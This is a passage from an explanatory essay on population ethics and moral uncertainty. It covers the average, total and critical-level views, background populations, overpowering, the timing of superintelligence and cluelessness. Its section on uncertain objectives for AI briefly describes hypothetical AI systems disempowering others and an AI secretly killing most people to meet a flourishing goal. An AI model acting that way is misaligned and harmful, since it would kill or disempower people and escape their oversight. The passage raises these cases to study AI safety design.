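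The objection supports separability but doesn't quite establish it. Tarsney and colleagues point out that an egalitarian might care about inequality only between people who trade with one another or belong to the same political community. On this view, it could be bad to add a child with a slightly good life to a community where everyone else is much better off. This violates separability, but the child's neighbours seem relevant in a way that the Egyptians don't. Someone might also accept a greater sacrifice to prevent human extinction if no other civilisation existed, which also makes unaffected beings matter.

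### What separability leaves

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson worked out how much separability rules out. Their result needs four further assumptions:

- Completeness: any two outcomes are comparable.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who has which life.
- Pareto: if the same people exist in two outcomes and some are better off in the first while nobody is worse off, the first is better.
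- Continuity: very small changes in welfare never cause a sudden jump in the ranking.

The only separable views that satisfy all four are critical-level views. These include the total view, whose critical level is zero, and prioritarian versions, which transform each person's welfare before subtracting the critical level.

Separability requires the critical level to be constant. Suppose adding one person at level c to some population leaves it exactly as good. By separability, this remains true if we add any other group to both sides of the comparison and then remove the original population from both. So c is neutral for every population. The average view violates this because its neutral level is the population's average, which varies between populations.

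A constant neutral level also lets us compare populations of different sizes. We can add people at level c to the smaller population until the sizes match, without changing its value. Separability and the other assumptions imply that we can then compare the two populations by adding up a value for each person.

Some views keep separability but reject another assumption. Views with a critical range reject completeness, and views on which higher goods outrank any amount of simple pleasure reject continuity. But the average view, variable-value views, most egalitarian views and the Saturation View have to reject separability.

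Weaker premises also lead to the same family. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) assumes only that the welfare of people who are already dead should not affect the ranking, which is close to the Egyptology intuition. With the paper's other assumptions, this again leads to critical-level views and their prioritarian relatives, and it rules out counting a person's welfare for less because she lives later. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber 2023) doesn't assume separability. It derives a view that adds up welfare mainly from conditions about risk, such as that one prospect is better than another if it turns out better however events unfold. Anyone who rejects separability therefore has to reject some of these premises too.

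### One fact about everyone else

A judge who accepts the average view can't ignore the background, but she may not need to know much about it. Suppose option P would add 10 people at a welfare level of 60, and option Q would add 100 people at 55. If nobody else ever existed, P would be better on the average view, because average welfare would be 60 rather than 55.

Now suppose that a million other people live at level 50 whatever happens. Each person in P is 10 points above that level, which gives P a surplus of 100. Each person in Q is 5 points above it, which gives Q a surplus of 500. An option raises the overall average by its surplus divided by the total number of people, which is about a million either way. Q therefore raises the average by about 0.0005 and P by about 0.0001. Q is now better, although nothing about P or Q has changed.

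| Background | Surplus of P | Surplus of Q | Better on the average view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | P |
| A million people at 50 | 100 | 500 | Q |
| A million people at 58 | 20 | −300 | P |

If the million live at 58, P wins again, because Q's people would pull the average down.

Comparing P with Q therefore doesn't settle which outcome is better by itself, but it does when combined with one rough fact about everyone else. With a background this large, Q is better if the background average is below about 54.4, and P is better if it is above that. A judge who knows only that most lives are much worse than 54 knows enough to decide.

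A critical-level view would assign these same surpluses to P and Q as their values if its critical level were 50 or 58. The two theories can thus agree about a case for different reasons. Defenders of the critical-level view have to settle the level by moral argument, while on the average view it depends on how well everyone else lives, which its defenders have to find out.

### When the background is very large

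Tarsney and Thomas prove that this pattern is general. If a critical-level view with level c ranks a group X above a group Y, the average view ranks X + Z above Y + Z, where Z is any large enough background population with average welfare c. They say the average view "converges" with the critical-level view.

For the average view, they also give a formula for how large is large enough. If V is a group's surplus and X is the group with the greater surplus, the background must contain more than

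(size of X × V of Y − size of Y × V of X) / (V of X − V of Y)

beings. For Q and P with a background at 50, this is (100 × 100 − 10 × 500)/(500 − 100), or 12.5. Thirteen people are therefore enough to make Q better, and the million in the example were far more than necessary.

Variable-value views converge with the same critical-level view, since they behave like the average view when populations are large. But there is no general formula for how large the population must be, because a variable-value view can stay arbitrarily close to the total view up to any given population size.

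When the background population is huge, several egalitarian views converge with prioritarian ones. Adding a few people then hardly changes the overall distribution of welfare, so how much a new person adds to inequality depends almost entirely on how far her welfare is from background levels. We can therefore calculate a value for each new person separately and add them up. For example, one view that Tarsney and Thomas study subtracts a penalty based on the average welfare gap between pairs of people. If everyone in the background is at level 0 and the penalty has half its maximum weight, a new life at level w contributes 0.5w when w is positive and 1.5w when w is negative. A point of welfare then counts three times as much below the background level as above it, which gives a kind of priority to the worse off.

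Not every egalitarian view becomes so sensible. Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber have proposed ranking everyone from worst off to best off and giving each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person before. Suppose a great many people have welfare 100, and we can add either two people at 99, or one at 98 and one at 1,000. If the background population is large enough, this view favours adding the two people at 99. The person at 1,000 ranks after everyone in the background, so her welfare gets almost no weight. Tarsney and Thomas use cases like this to argue against the view.

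### How many beings have already lived?

These results matter in practice only if the real background is large. Fewer than ten billion people are alive now, and about a hundred billion have ever lived. But most of the background may not be human. Tarsney and Thomas start from an estimate that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive today, and assume that earlier populations were at least as large and that only a tenth of them die each year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, this gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. The real number is probably much higher, because most small mammals live less than the ten years that this death rate implies.

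| Who counts | Approximate number in the past |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 10¹¹ |
| Mammals, weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons | 10¹³ |
| Mammals, each counting as a fiftieth of a human | 10¹⁶ |
| Mammals, each counting as one | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| All vertebrates of the last 500 million years | 5 × 10²⁰ |

The weighted rows are included to answer the objection that a mouse should not count for as much as a person. They treat mice as typical mammals, and the weight of one fiftieth is the philosopher Shelly Kagan's suggestion for mice. All the animal rows assume that these animals have welfare.

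In the earlier choice between ten billion humans at level 200 and ten trillion digital minds at level 1, the average view ranked the human future higher by 200 to 1, but that comparison left out the past. If past animals had an average welfare of about zero, Tarsney and Thomas's formula implies that about 2.5 trillion of them would be enough to reverse the result. On the estimates above, counting each past mammal as one individual gives a background population more than 250,000 times that size, so the average view would favour the digital future. If only humans count, the background population is too small to reverse the result, and the human future still comes out ahead, provided that past human lives were not terrible on average.

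Weighting by lifespan changes the result again. A judge who gives mice less weight because they live briefly must also give less weight to minds that live for a week, and the human future then ranks first by a wide margin.

The reversal also depends on how good the animals' lives were. If the background is very large, the human future ranks higher when the background's average welfare is above about 0.8, on a scale where the humans are at 200. Tarsney and Thomas think the average is probably close to zero if small animals dominate the background, since most such animals die young, and it may well be negative. If advanced alien civilisations dominate instead, they think the average could be almost anything. The bounded judge can replace a vast amount of information about the past with this one average, but to estimate it she has to place a vole's life on the same scale as a human's, which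 is about as hard as placing a digital mind on it.

### How large is large enough?

The future could be much larger than the past. To see how this affects the average view, Tarsney and Thomas consider how much welfare the present generation should give up to slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent all later generations. They assume 10¹⁰ people today at an average welfare of 1, 10¹⁷ later people at an average of 2 if there is no catastrophe, a background average of zero and a 50% chance of catastrophe. They also assume that we should maximise expected average welfare, which they call a natural default, though they don't claim to have a strong argument for it. Their figures imply the following sacrifices for reducing the risk by one in a billion.

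| View | Size of background | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.0000002% |
| Average | 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Critical-level, with a level of zero | Any | 2% |

With no background, the catastrophe is fairly unimportant on the average view, and the number of future people hardly matters. With a background of 10¹³, the acceptable sacrifice is two thousand times as large, but still far below what the critical-level view supports. The two views agree closely only when the background is much larger than the possible future.

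The figure of 10¹⁷ is based on humanity staying on Earth at its present size for a billion years. Nick Bostrom has estimated that a civilisation of digital minds spread across the reachable universe could contain 10⁵² lives of a hundred subjective years each. All the vertebrates that have ever lived would be a negligible fraction of that number. When a judge compares two futures of this size, the past barely affects the average, so under the average view the comparison again depends roughly on how well people live in each.

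The background could still be larger if there are aliens. Tarsney and Thomas note that the whole universe appears to be at least a hundred times the size of the part we could ever reach. If civilisations arise in many places, at least 99% of them should be out of reach, and their populations might be far larger than ours. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about this than about their estimate for past mammals, which seems right, since nobody has found any aliens. For the largest futures, a defender of the average view would therefore need to know whether other civilisations exist and how well their members live, and she has no obvious way to find out.

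She could try to avoid the problem by counting only beings whom present choices could affect, which excludes the past and the distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas object that it would be strange to make one's own region of the universe better while making the universe as a whole worse. They also show that people who follow such a rule can work against one another. In their example, Ann first chooses between adding one person at level 0 now and one at −1 later. Ben then chooses between adding three people at 5 and one at 6, also later.

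If Ann adds the person at 0, that life is over by the time Ben chooses, so he ignores it and adds the one person at 6, which makes the average 3 from Ann's point of view. If she adds the person at −1, Ben has to count that life, so he adds the three people at 5 to bring the average up to 3.5. Ann therefore creates the miserable person. They would both have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, even though they accept the same theory and know the same facts.

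If a view depends on the background, other people can also influence its followers by changing that background. In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) imagine that everyone in the Milky Way accepts the average view and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy accepts the total view. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and send us proof. With so many beings near zero welfare in the background, we would start choosing whatever produced the most total welfare, as the Andromedans wanted. We could not influence them this way, because their view is separable. Such a case is unlikely to arise soon.

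### Smaller circles

Another option is a compromise on which some unaffected beings matter and others don't. In 2023, the philosopher Kalle Grill proposed adding up the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each period, such as a year. He intended this only for future lives worth living. A long, prosperous future would then be much better than an empty one, as on the total view, but doubling the number of people born each year would make no difference. The Egyptians would not matter either, because they belong to a different period.

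Tarsney and colleagues reply that the view merely replaces the ancient Egyptians with other irrelevant people. A woman in ancient Mesoamerica deciding whether to have a child would have to consider the Egyptians of her own time, whom she could never have heard of. If animals count, a couple today might have a reason to avoid conceiving in a year when huge numbers of cicadas hatch. It may be unclear which beings in distant galaxies were born in the same year, since special relativity implies that the answer can depend on the observer's motion.

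Their most serious objection uses three people who exist in both of two outcomes.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| First person | Born in period 2, welfare 11 | Born in period 2, welfare 10 |
| Second person | Born in period 1, welfare 21 | Born in period 2, welfare 20 |
| Third person | Born in period 1, welfare 31 | Born in period 1, welfare 30 |
| Sum of averages | 26 + 11 = 37 | 30 + 15 = 45 |

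Everyone is worse off in B, but Grill's view ranks B higher. Moving the second person to the later period raises the average in both periods, because she was below average in the first and is above average in the second. Neither the total view nor the average view has this implication.

Grill's motivation was the idea that it matters how well future generations live but not how many people they contain. Tarsney and colleagues agree that people have intuitions like this, but think the procreation asymmetry or a critical range captures them better. The objection seems decisive against the sum of averages as a theory of value. It also has some practical importance because, as Tarsney and colleagues note, economists who model climate policy often add up averages for successive periods, partly to make the calculations easier.

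On the Saturation View, the lives relevant to a comparison are those similar to the affected lives, instead of those that begin at the same time. The view gives less value to an experience when there are already many like it, so it can't be fully separable. But Forethought's draft shows that it satisfies a limited version of separability. A background population makes no difference to how X and Y compare if it contributes only to parts of the landscape of experience that neither X nor Y reaches. Aliens whose experiences are nothing like ours would then be irrelevant, and so would Egyptians whose lives were different enough from the ones we might create.

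This limited principle never applies in the nine-cell model, because every type of experience there reaches the central cell, so no two types are fully separate. MacAskill therefore proposes that, in the full theory, each experience should reach only a tiny part of a landscape with at least trillions of trillions of cells. He also thinks the remaining violations are intuitive. For example, if perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, that would seem relevant to whether we should create another.

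This probably answers the Egyptology objection well enough for ordinary choices. It is less helpful for a judge comparing civilisations of digital minds, because very large populations are more likely to overlap with one another and with whatever exists elsewhere. She would then need to know which experiences are already common in the universe.

### If the universe is infinite

The universe may also be infinite and contain infinitely many beings. In that case it is hard to say what the total view implies. Total welfare is infinite whether infinitely many people are at welfare level 2 or at level 1, so on the usual understanding of infinity neither total is greater. If infinitely many people have good lives and infinitely many have bad ones, there may be no total. If the total is already infinite, a finite improvement, such as ending a famine, doesn't change it.

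Some very plausible principles also conflict. Suppose infinitely many people exist, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world A, everyone with an even number lives at level 1 and everyone else at level 0. World B contains the same people, but only those whose number is a multiple of four live at level 1, and everyone else lives at level 0. Persons 2, 6, 10 and so on are better off in A, and nobody is worse off, so A is better by the Pareto principle.

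But each world has infinitely many people at level 1 and infinitely many at level 0. We can therefore pair every person in A with a person in B who has the same welfare, leaving nobody out. If it makes no difference who has which life, the worlds are equally good. So we have to give up either the Pareto principle or this strong form of impartiality. Many theorists keep Pareto and require impartiality only when finitely many people swap places.

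Comparing only what changes avoids much of this trouble. The 2022 version of Tarsney and Thomas's paper describes a method from Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne. It takes the difference in each person's welfare between two outcomes and adds up the differences, counting the welfare of anyone who doesn't exist in an outcome as zero. If a famine lowers a million people's welfare by 30 points each, the famine outcome is worse by 30 million points, even if infinitely many people live elsewhere. The method works whenever a choice affects only finitely many beings. We could adapt it to a critical-level view by adjusting each life's value first.

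Tarsney and Thomas suggest that an infinite background could even simplify matters for the average view. The view agrees more closely with a critical-level view as the background grows, so it would be natural for the two to agree exactly when the background is infinite. But this requires defining an average for infinitely many beings. One proposal is to use the limit of the average within a region of space and time as the region expands, but that limit may not exist, or it may depend on where the region starts.

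If two outcomes differ for infinitely many beings, adding up the differences may not work. Expansionist theories, one of which Hayden Wilkinson has defended, instead rank one outcome above another if its total value within a region stays higher as the region grows. They can rank infinitely many people at welfare level 2 above infinitely many at level 1 if the people occupy the same places. But the ranking depends on where things are. One objection, in Forethought's draft, is that moving infinitely many happy planets an inch closer together could outweigh adding any finite number of terrible ones, because it would put more happiness into each region.

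Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. If ω is the total for an endless series of people at level 1, the same series at level 2 totals 2ω, which is greater. A finite gain, such as ending a famine, also increases the total, because ω + 1 is greater than ω.

MacAskill, who defends a rival view, objects that some totals are still arbitrary. If successive generations have welfare +1, −2, +3, −4 and so on, the running total is 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. The total's hyperreal value is about ω/2 or −ω/2, depending on a technical choice about which positions in the series count. Ord suggests treating a comparison as settled only if it has the same result under every such choice, which leaves some worlds unranked.

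The Saturation View avoids infinite totals by limiting how good or bad a world can be. But MacAskill acknowledges that an infinite universe might already contain infinitely many experiences of every kind. In the simplest version of his view, nothing we did would then change how good the world is. He leans towards adding hyperreal numbers to rank worlds that would otherwise tie.

### Who is affected

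Separability lets a judge ignore beings whose lives are the same in both outcomes, but not those whose lives differ, however far away or long after her they live. Suppose two treaties on space settlement have identical effects for fifty years, but one later leads to a much larger civilisation with a different way of life. If the judge considers only the first fifty years, she will think the treaties are equally good. Separability doesn't justify stopping there, because the choice also affects people who live later.

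This restriction matters little when a choice has small effects. Tarsney and Thomas think that most choices will hardly change how many wild animals live at each welfare level over the next century, and that even spending a million dollars on malaria nets leaves most of the present human population in the background. The restriction matters more for a decision that shapes all later civilisation. If 10¹⁷ people could live after us, the ten billion alive now are about a ten-millionth of those the decision could affect.

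The two futures from the opening example have no lives in common, since everyone in the first is at level 200 and everyone in the second is at level 1. On a separable view, the judge can ignore the Egyptians, the voles and the aliens, but she still has to count every life in both futures. She also has to choose a critical level, because the digital future is better if that level is below about 0.8 and the human future is better if it is above that.

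## What should one do when unsure which ranking is right?

A judge who knew every life in the human and digital futures might still be unsure whether the total view, the average view or a critical-level view is correct. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, to distinguish it from uncertainty about facts. The impossibility theorems make this uncertainty hard to avoid, since every theory gives up something plausible. More argument might eventually settle the question, but some decisions will come before then, and *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) points out that doing nothing is also a choice.

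### Four ways to decide

The simplest proposal, My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory seems most probable. But someone who takes many theories seriously may have only 10% credence in her favourite, and could choose an option she is 90% sure is much worse. The advice also depends on how we count theories. Suppose she gives 40% credence to the average view and 20% each to critical-level views with levels of 0, 2 and 5. The average view is her favourite if the three critical-level views count separately, but not if they count as one theory.

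Another proposal treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each option, we multiply its value under each theory by our credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory supports it, which may depend on duties as well as outcomes. Greaves and Ord consider only rankings of outcomes, and call their version expected moral value. This approach takes account of how much is at stake, so an option that is slightly better under theories with 60% of our credence can still have a lower total if it is vastly worse under the rest.

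Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain before they vote. Delegates for a person-affecting view might support a cheap measure against extinction in return for more spending on healthcare. One standard bargaining rule picks the option with the largest product of the sides' gains, measured from what happens if talks fail. Doubling all the values one theory assigns doubles every product, so the choice stays the same. But someone has to decide what happens if talks fail, and delegates whose theory does well in that case can hold out for more.

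We could also choose the option that most views accept. An earlier example compared 10 billion lives at a welfare level of 80 (A), a trillion at 1 (B) and 20 billion at 60 (C). Three of the five views rank C above A and four rank C above B, so C would win if each view had one vote. However, simple voting ignores how much is at stake on each view, and majority preferences can form a cycle, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

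Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, reject all of this and say that people should follow the true theory even if they can't tell which it is. That may be correct as a standard, but a judge who is unsure which theory is true can't use it to decide what to do.

### Putting theories on one scale

Calculating expected value across theories requires a common scale for their values, which the theories don't provide. Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare 50 with sixteen at 25. The larger group has 200 more total welfare and an average that is 25 lower. Someone with equal credence in the total and average views might calculate ½ × 200 − ½ × 25, which favours the larger group. But multiplying all of the average view's values by a million leaves its ranking unchanged and makes the calculation strongly favour the smaller group. Some philosophers, including John Broome, conclude that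 such comparisons between theories are impossible.

Others have tried to find a common scale:

- We can look for a case where two theories seem to agree. The total view and presentism both value benefits to people who already exist, so we can give such a benefit the same value on each.
- We can give each theory an equal say, for example by making the gap between its best and worst options the same size. The result then depends on which options we include.
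- We can suppose that there is a universal scale, and that the average view comes in many versions, some of which consider everything more important than others do. We then need a credence in each version.

### How large numbers take over

Suppose 10 billion people exist at welfare level 50, nobody else counts, and a judge has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view. She scales the two views so that giving one existing person one extra point of welfare has the same value on both. The extra point raises the total by 1 and the average by one ten-billionth, so she multiplies changes in the average by 10 billion. She then considers adding a large number of lives at level 10.

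| | Adding 10¹² lives | Adding 10¹⁴ lives |
|---|---|---|
| Change in total welfare | +10 trillion | +1,000 trillion |
| Change in average welfare | −39.6 | −40.0 |
| Change in average, rescaled | −0.396 trillion | −0.400 trillion |
| Expected change in value | −0.29 trillion | +9.6 trillion |

Adding a trillion lives is worse in expectation, but adding a hundred trillion is better, and the turning point is about 4 trillion. This is because the total keeps growing as people are added, while the average can't fall by more than 40 points. Reducing the judge's credence in the total view to one in a million would only raise the turning point to about 40,000 trillion.

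Greaves and Ord call this overpowering. They prove that it happens in large enough populations when the total view is weighed against average, variable-value and certain person-affecting views, in choices about adding people, risking extinction and settling space.

Strictly speaking, the view that ends up determining the ranking is a critical-level view. If a judge has credence in several critical levels, her expected values are the same as if she gave all that credence to their weighted average. In the opening example, the ranking changes at a critical level of about 0.8. A judge who divides her credence between the total view and a critical level of 2 should therefore choose the human future if she gives the critical level of 2 more than about 40%, and the digital future if she gives it less, but few people could say whether their credence is above or below that.

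Tarsney and Thomas showed that the average view behaves like a critical-level view when the background population is large, so overpowering can fail in that case too. If 10²⁰ beings at level 50 existed elsewhere, the average view's objection to adding lives at level 10 would keep growing with the number added, and would still prevail at a hundred trillion lives. If the background average were close to zero, the average view would favour adding those lives.

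Negative utilitarianism, which Greaves and Ord do not test, is another exception. If every future life contains some suffering, the future's disvalue on this view also grows without limit as the number of lives increases. Suppose each life contains 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and both views give a unit of suffering the same weight. Each life is then worth +80 on the total view and −10 on negative utilitarianism, so the negative utilitarian verdict prevails for anyone with more than eight times as much credence in that view as in the total view. Few philosophers are that confident in it, but for those who are, adding more such lives would not reverse the verdict.

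### Insight or fanaticism?

Greaves and Ord estimate whether overpowering would happen in practice. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people each century, and that the present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. If the total view and a person-affecting view value benefits to existing people equally, the total view's case for the sacrifice is 99 times as strong as the person-affecting view's case against it, so about 1% credence in the total view is enough to justify it. In their example of settling 100,000 planets, the ratio is a hundred million. If the theories are instead scaled to have equal influence, they find that overpowering is harder to produce and that whether it happens depends on the details.

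One reaction is to welcome this as a useful discovery. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, because a fire would do so much damage. A theory that might be true, and on which an enormous amount is at stake, seems to deserve similar attention. Greaves and Ord think an honest inquirer should give at least about 1% credence to the total or critical-level views, given how serious the problems with the alternatives are. They add that avoiding extinction is hardly a repugnant recommendation.

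The opposite reaction is that the result discredits maximizing expected value, because it shows that the method leads to fanaticism, the implication that any sure good is worse than a tiny chance of some large enough good. In Bostrom's example of Pascal's Mugging, an unarmed man asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to repay you with any amount of good you name. If you have any credence in his story, you can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Similarly, if someone has the slightest credence in the total view, then for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely above her effective critical level ranks higher. Greaves and Ord concede that this may be a reason to reject the method in such extreme cases, and they don't argue against readers who reject it altogether.

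The insurance comparison seems fair for a credence of a few per cent and a future like the one in their extinction example. It is less convincing when the future contains far more lives. With Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² possible digital lives, each at level 10, a credence of one in 10⁴¹ would be enough for the total view to outweigh the average view in the worked example. We could ignore theories below some minimum credence, but then we would again have to decide how to count theories, because anyone can divide a theory into versions so specific that each falls below the minimum.

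### Uncertain objectives for AI

Moral uncertainty could also affect how people design AI systems. Eckersley considers systems whose decisions affect who lives and how well, such as software that allocates doctors' time, autonomous weapons, and highly capable AI that acts without supervision. If such a system ranks all outcomes in a single order, it must violate at least one of the principles in an impossibility theorem. He argues that learning the order from human choices doesn't help, because people's choices reflect the same conflicting principles. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build a system that rejects any one principle while people disagree so much about which to give up.

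Eckersley proposes that high-stakes systems should have uncertain objectives. A system could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assign a probability that one outcome is better than another. If it assigns probabilities, it might act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask a person.

He also proves how much uncertainty this requires. If n plausible comparisons form a cycle, every complete ranking contradicts at least one of them, so their probabilities of error add up to at least 1, and at least one comparison has a probability of error of 1/n or more. The earlier chain from 1,000 excellent lives to a million mediocre ones had twenty steps. Adding the judgement that the first population is better than the last makes 21 comparisons, so a system could be about 95% confident in each. But the steps rely on only two principles. If each principle counts as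 a single claim, which is wrong if it fails anywhere, then the two principles and the judgement about the first and last populations make three claims, and at least one of them must have a probability of error of a third or more.

Eckersley claims more broadly that uncertainty would make powerful systems safer. He conjectures that a system certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that one with an uncertain objective won't try to unless others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and there is reason to doubt the second, because a system might be unsure which future is best but confident that it could bring about more of any good future if nobody could interfere.

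Much also depends on how the system acts on its uncertainty. If it maximises expected value across several rankings, it still has a single objective, and Greaves and Ord's result suggests that this objective would often resemble a critical-level view when populations are large. Eckersley's proposal offers protection mainly because it requires the system to ask a person when it is unsure.

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, think that methods based on uncertain objectives miss the underlying problem, which is that designers score outcomes as if they were detached observers. An AI told to make everyone flourish might secretly kill most people until the few survivors all flourish. This outcome would score well even though it would horrify the people who set the goal. Aliman and Kester want the score to include how evaluators respond to both the outcome and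 how it comes about. Society would update the scores over time, perhaps using virtual reality to let people experience possible futures.

They say Arrhenius's theorem doesn't apply to rankings of this kind because his conditions compare populations by welfare, whereas their rankings also depend on who is judging. They illustrate this with a huge population whose lives are barely acceptable. Its members might find a change to a small population with excellent lives repugnant, since it could involve most of them dying out.

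This is a good reason not to score outcomes without looking at how they come about. As a response to the theorem, though, the proposal mostly replaces the question of which population is better with the question of which one the evaluators can accept. Experiments by Caviola and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' reactions may also be inconsistent. The proposal also gives present people authority over a future whose inhabitants may not share their reactions.

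### Where most theories agree

Most theories support some policies, such as preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone now alive. This is good for existing people, which satisfies most person-affecting views, and it protects later generations, which satisfies the total view if their lives are good. Greaves and Ord note that even the average view may favour survival, because living standards have risen so much that later generations at today's level would raise the average for all humans who ever live. The main exceptions are negative utilitarianism and critical-level views on which most future lives would fall below the critical level.

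The theories differ much more on how much to sacrifice. With Greaves and Ord's figures, reducing the risk by one in 100,000 is worth up to 10% of the present generation's lifetime welfare on the total view. A presentist would give up at most about 0.001%, even if the catastrophe would kill everyone alive. Totalists and presentists would both support precautions that require little sacrifice, but would disagree about any that require a serious one.

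### How fast to build superintelligence

The pace of AI development is a harder case, because delay can be good for future generations and bad for people who are old or ill now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work and sets aside digital minds and other considerations he calls "arcane".

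In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes wrong, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately gives a higher life expectancy than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the probability of disaster, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

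Bostrom then assumes that the risk of a launch falls over time as safety research progresses, but that about 2.5% of people die each year of delay. The second column of the table applies his formula to an initial risk of 50%. The third adapts it, for illustration, to a judge who cares only about whether humanity has a long future, and who thinks there is a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI will end it.

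| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Best delay for existing people | Best delay for a long future |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3 years |

The two perspectives differ most when safety is hardest to achieve. If safety research is slow, existing people gain too little from waiting, because most of them would die before the risk had fallen much, but the progress is still worth waiting for if a very long future is at stake.

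Neither perspective requires eliminating the risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few per cent. He also worried that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept larger risks.

The best launch date for existing people also depends on other assumptions. Giving less weight to later years of life favours waiting longer in the basic model, while giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick are least able to wait. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a system that is ready to deploy. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards that point and then being prepared to pause, typically for months or a few years. He stresses that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and warns that a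 badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes.

Critics mostly object to the starting point. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit replied that besides long and pleasant lives, existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter said that the choice of ethical framework determines the answer, and that the paper often states its conclusions without repeating the condition they depend on. Others pointed out that advanced AI could lead to fates worse than death, which the simple model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as largely a case for rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

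Bostrom answered on the forum that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be one group in a moral parliament. He also argued that governments already act more as if they aim to benefit their current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that they should act this way. The critics are right that the choice of framework largely determines the conclusion, as the table shows, but this is also a reason to study what each framework implies. Kulveit's objection is especially strong because it doesn't depend on rejecting person-affecting views. If existing people care about what happens after they die, a policy that serves their interests has to take that into account.

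If we maximise expected value, even a small credence in the total view favours the longer delays. Suppose humanity survives for a million years at its present size. Later people would live about a million years of life for each person alive today, compared with the 1,400 years that each existing person could gain. If every year counts equally, 1% credence in the total view carries about seven times as much weight as 99% in a view that counts only existing people. This assumes that an AI catastrophe would leave no beings whose welfare matters. If the AI systems that replaced humanity had good lives, the catastrophe might be much less bad on the total view.

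A moral parliament would probably give existing people more influence. When the risk falls by half each year, its delegates could plausibly agree on a delay of four to eight years. When it falls by 1% a year, one side wants to launch immediately and the other wants to wait 170 years. An 85-year delay would be a poor compromise, because most people now alive would be dead by then and the risk would still be about 21%.

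## Can anyone tell which present act leads to the better future?

The calculations about delaying superintelligence assumed that waiting lowers the risk of disaster by a known percentage each year. But nobody knows that percentage, and a badly designed pause might raise the risk. So someone who is sure which of two futures is better may still not know which policy makes it more likely.

### A boy in the Danube

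Johann Kühberger, once director of music at Passau cathedral, reportedly told his successor that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were boys. Mogensen (2019) uses the story in *Maximal cluelessness* to show how a good deed can have terrible consequences. If the story is true, everything that led Kühberger to the river that day also had those consequences, including his parents' decision to conceive him when they did.

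In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman turned this worry into an argument against consequentialism, summarized in a handout for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*. Many acts affect who will be born, either directly, as killing does, or by slightly changing when people meet. Each new person affects others in turn, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total. If an act is right only when its actual consequences are the best available, people can hardly ever tell whether an act is right. This applies even to Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, which had enormous effects on who was born later. But we know that his decision was wrong, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

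Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the effects of an act grow over time. Helping an old lady across the road, for example, changes other people's journeys by a few seconds, and eventually changes which children they conceive. Everything those children and their descendants do then follows from that help. Greaves uses the example to answer consequentialists who might say that long-run effects fade, as J. J. C. Smart did when he compared them to ripples on a pond.

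Another reply is that good and bad effects cancel out. Suppose each later effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, independently of the others. Some cancelling is almost certain, but the typical size of the net effect grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 units after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000. Greaves therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out for the best.

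### Stories that cancel

Greaves denies that this makes the choice difficult. The helper can only go by the expected value of each option. Helping the old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past could too, in an exactly parallel way. If the two possibilities are equally probable, they cancel out, and helping has the higher expected value because it benefits the old lady. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness.

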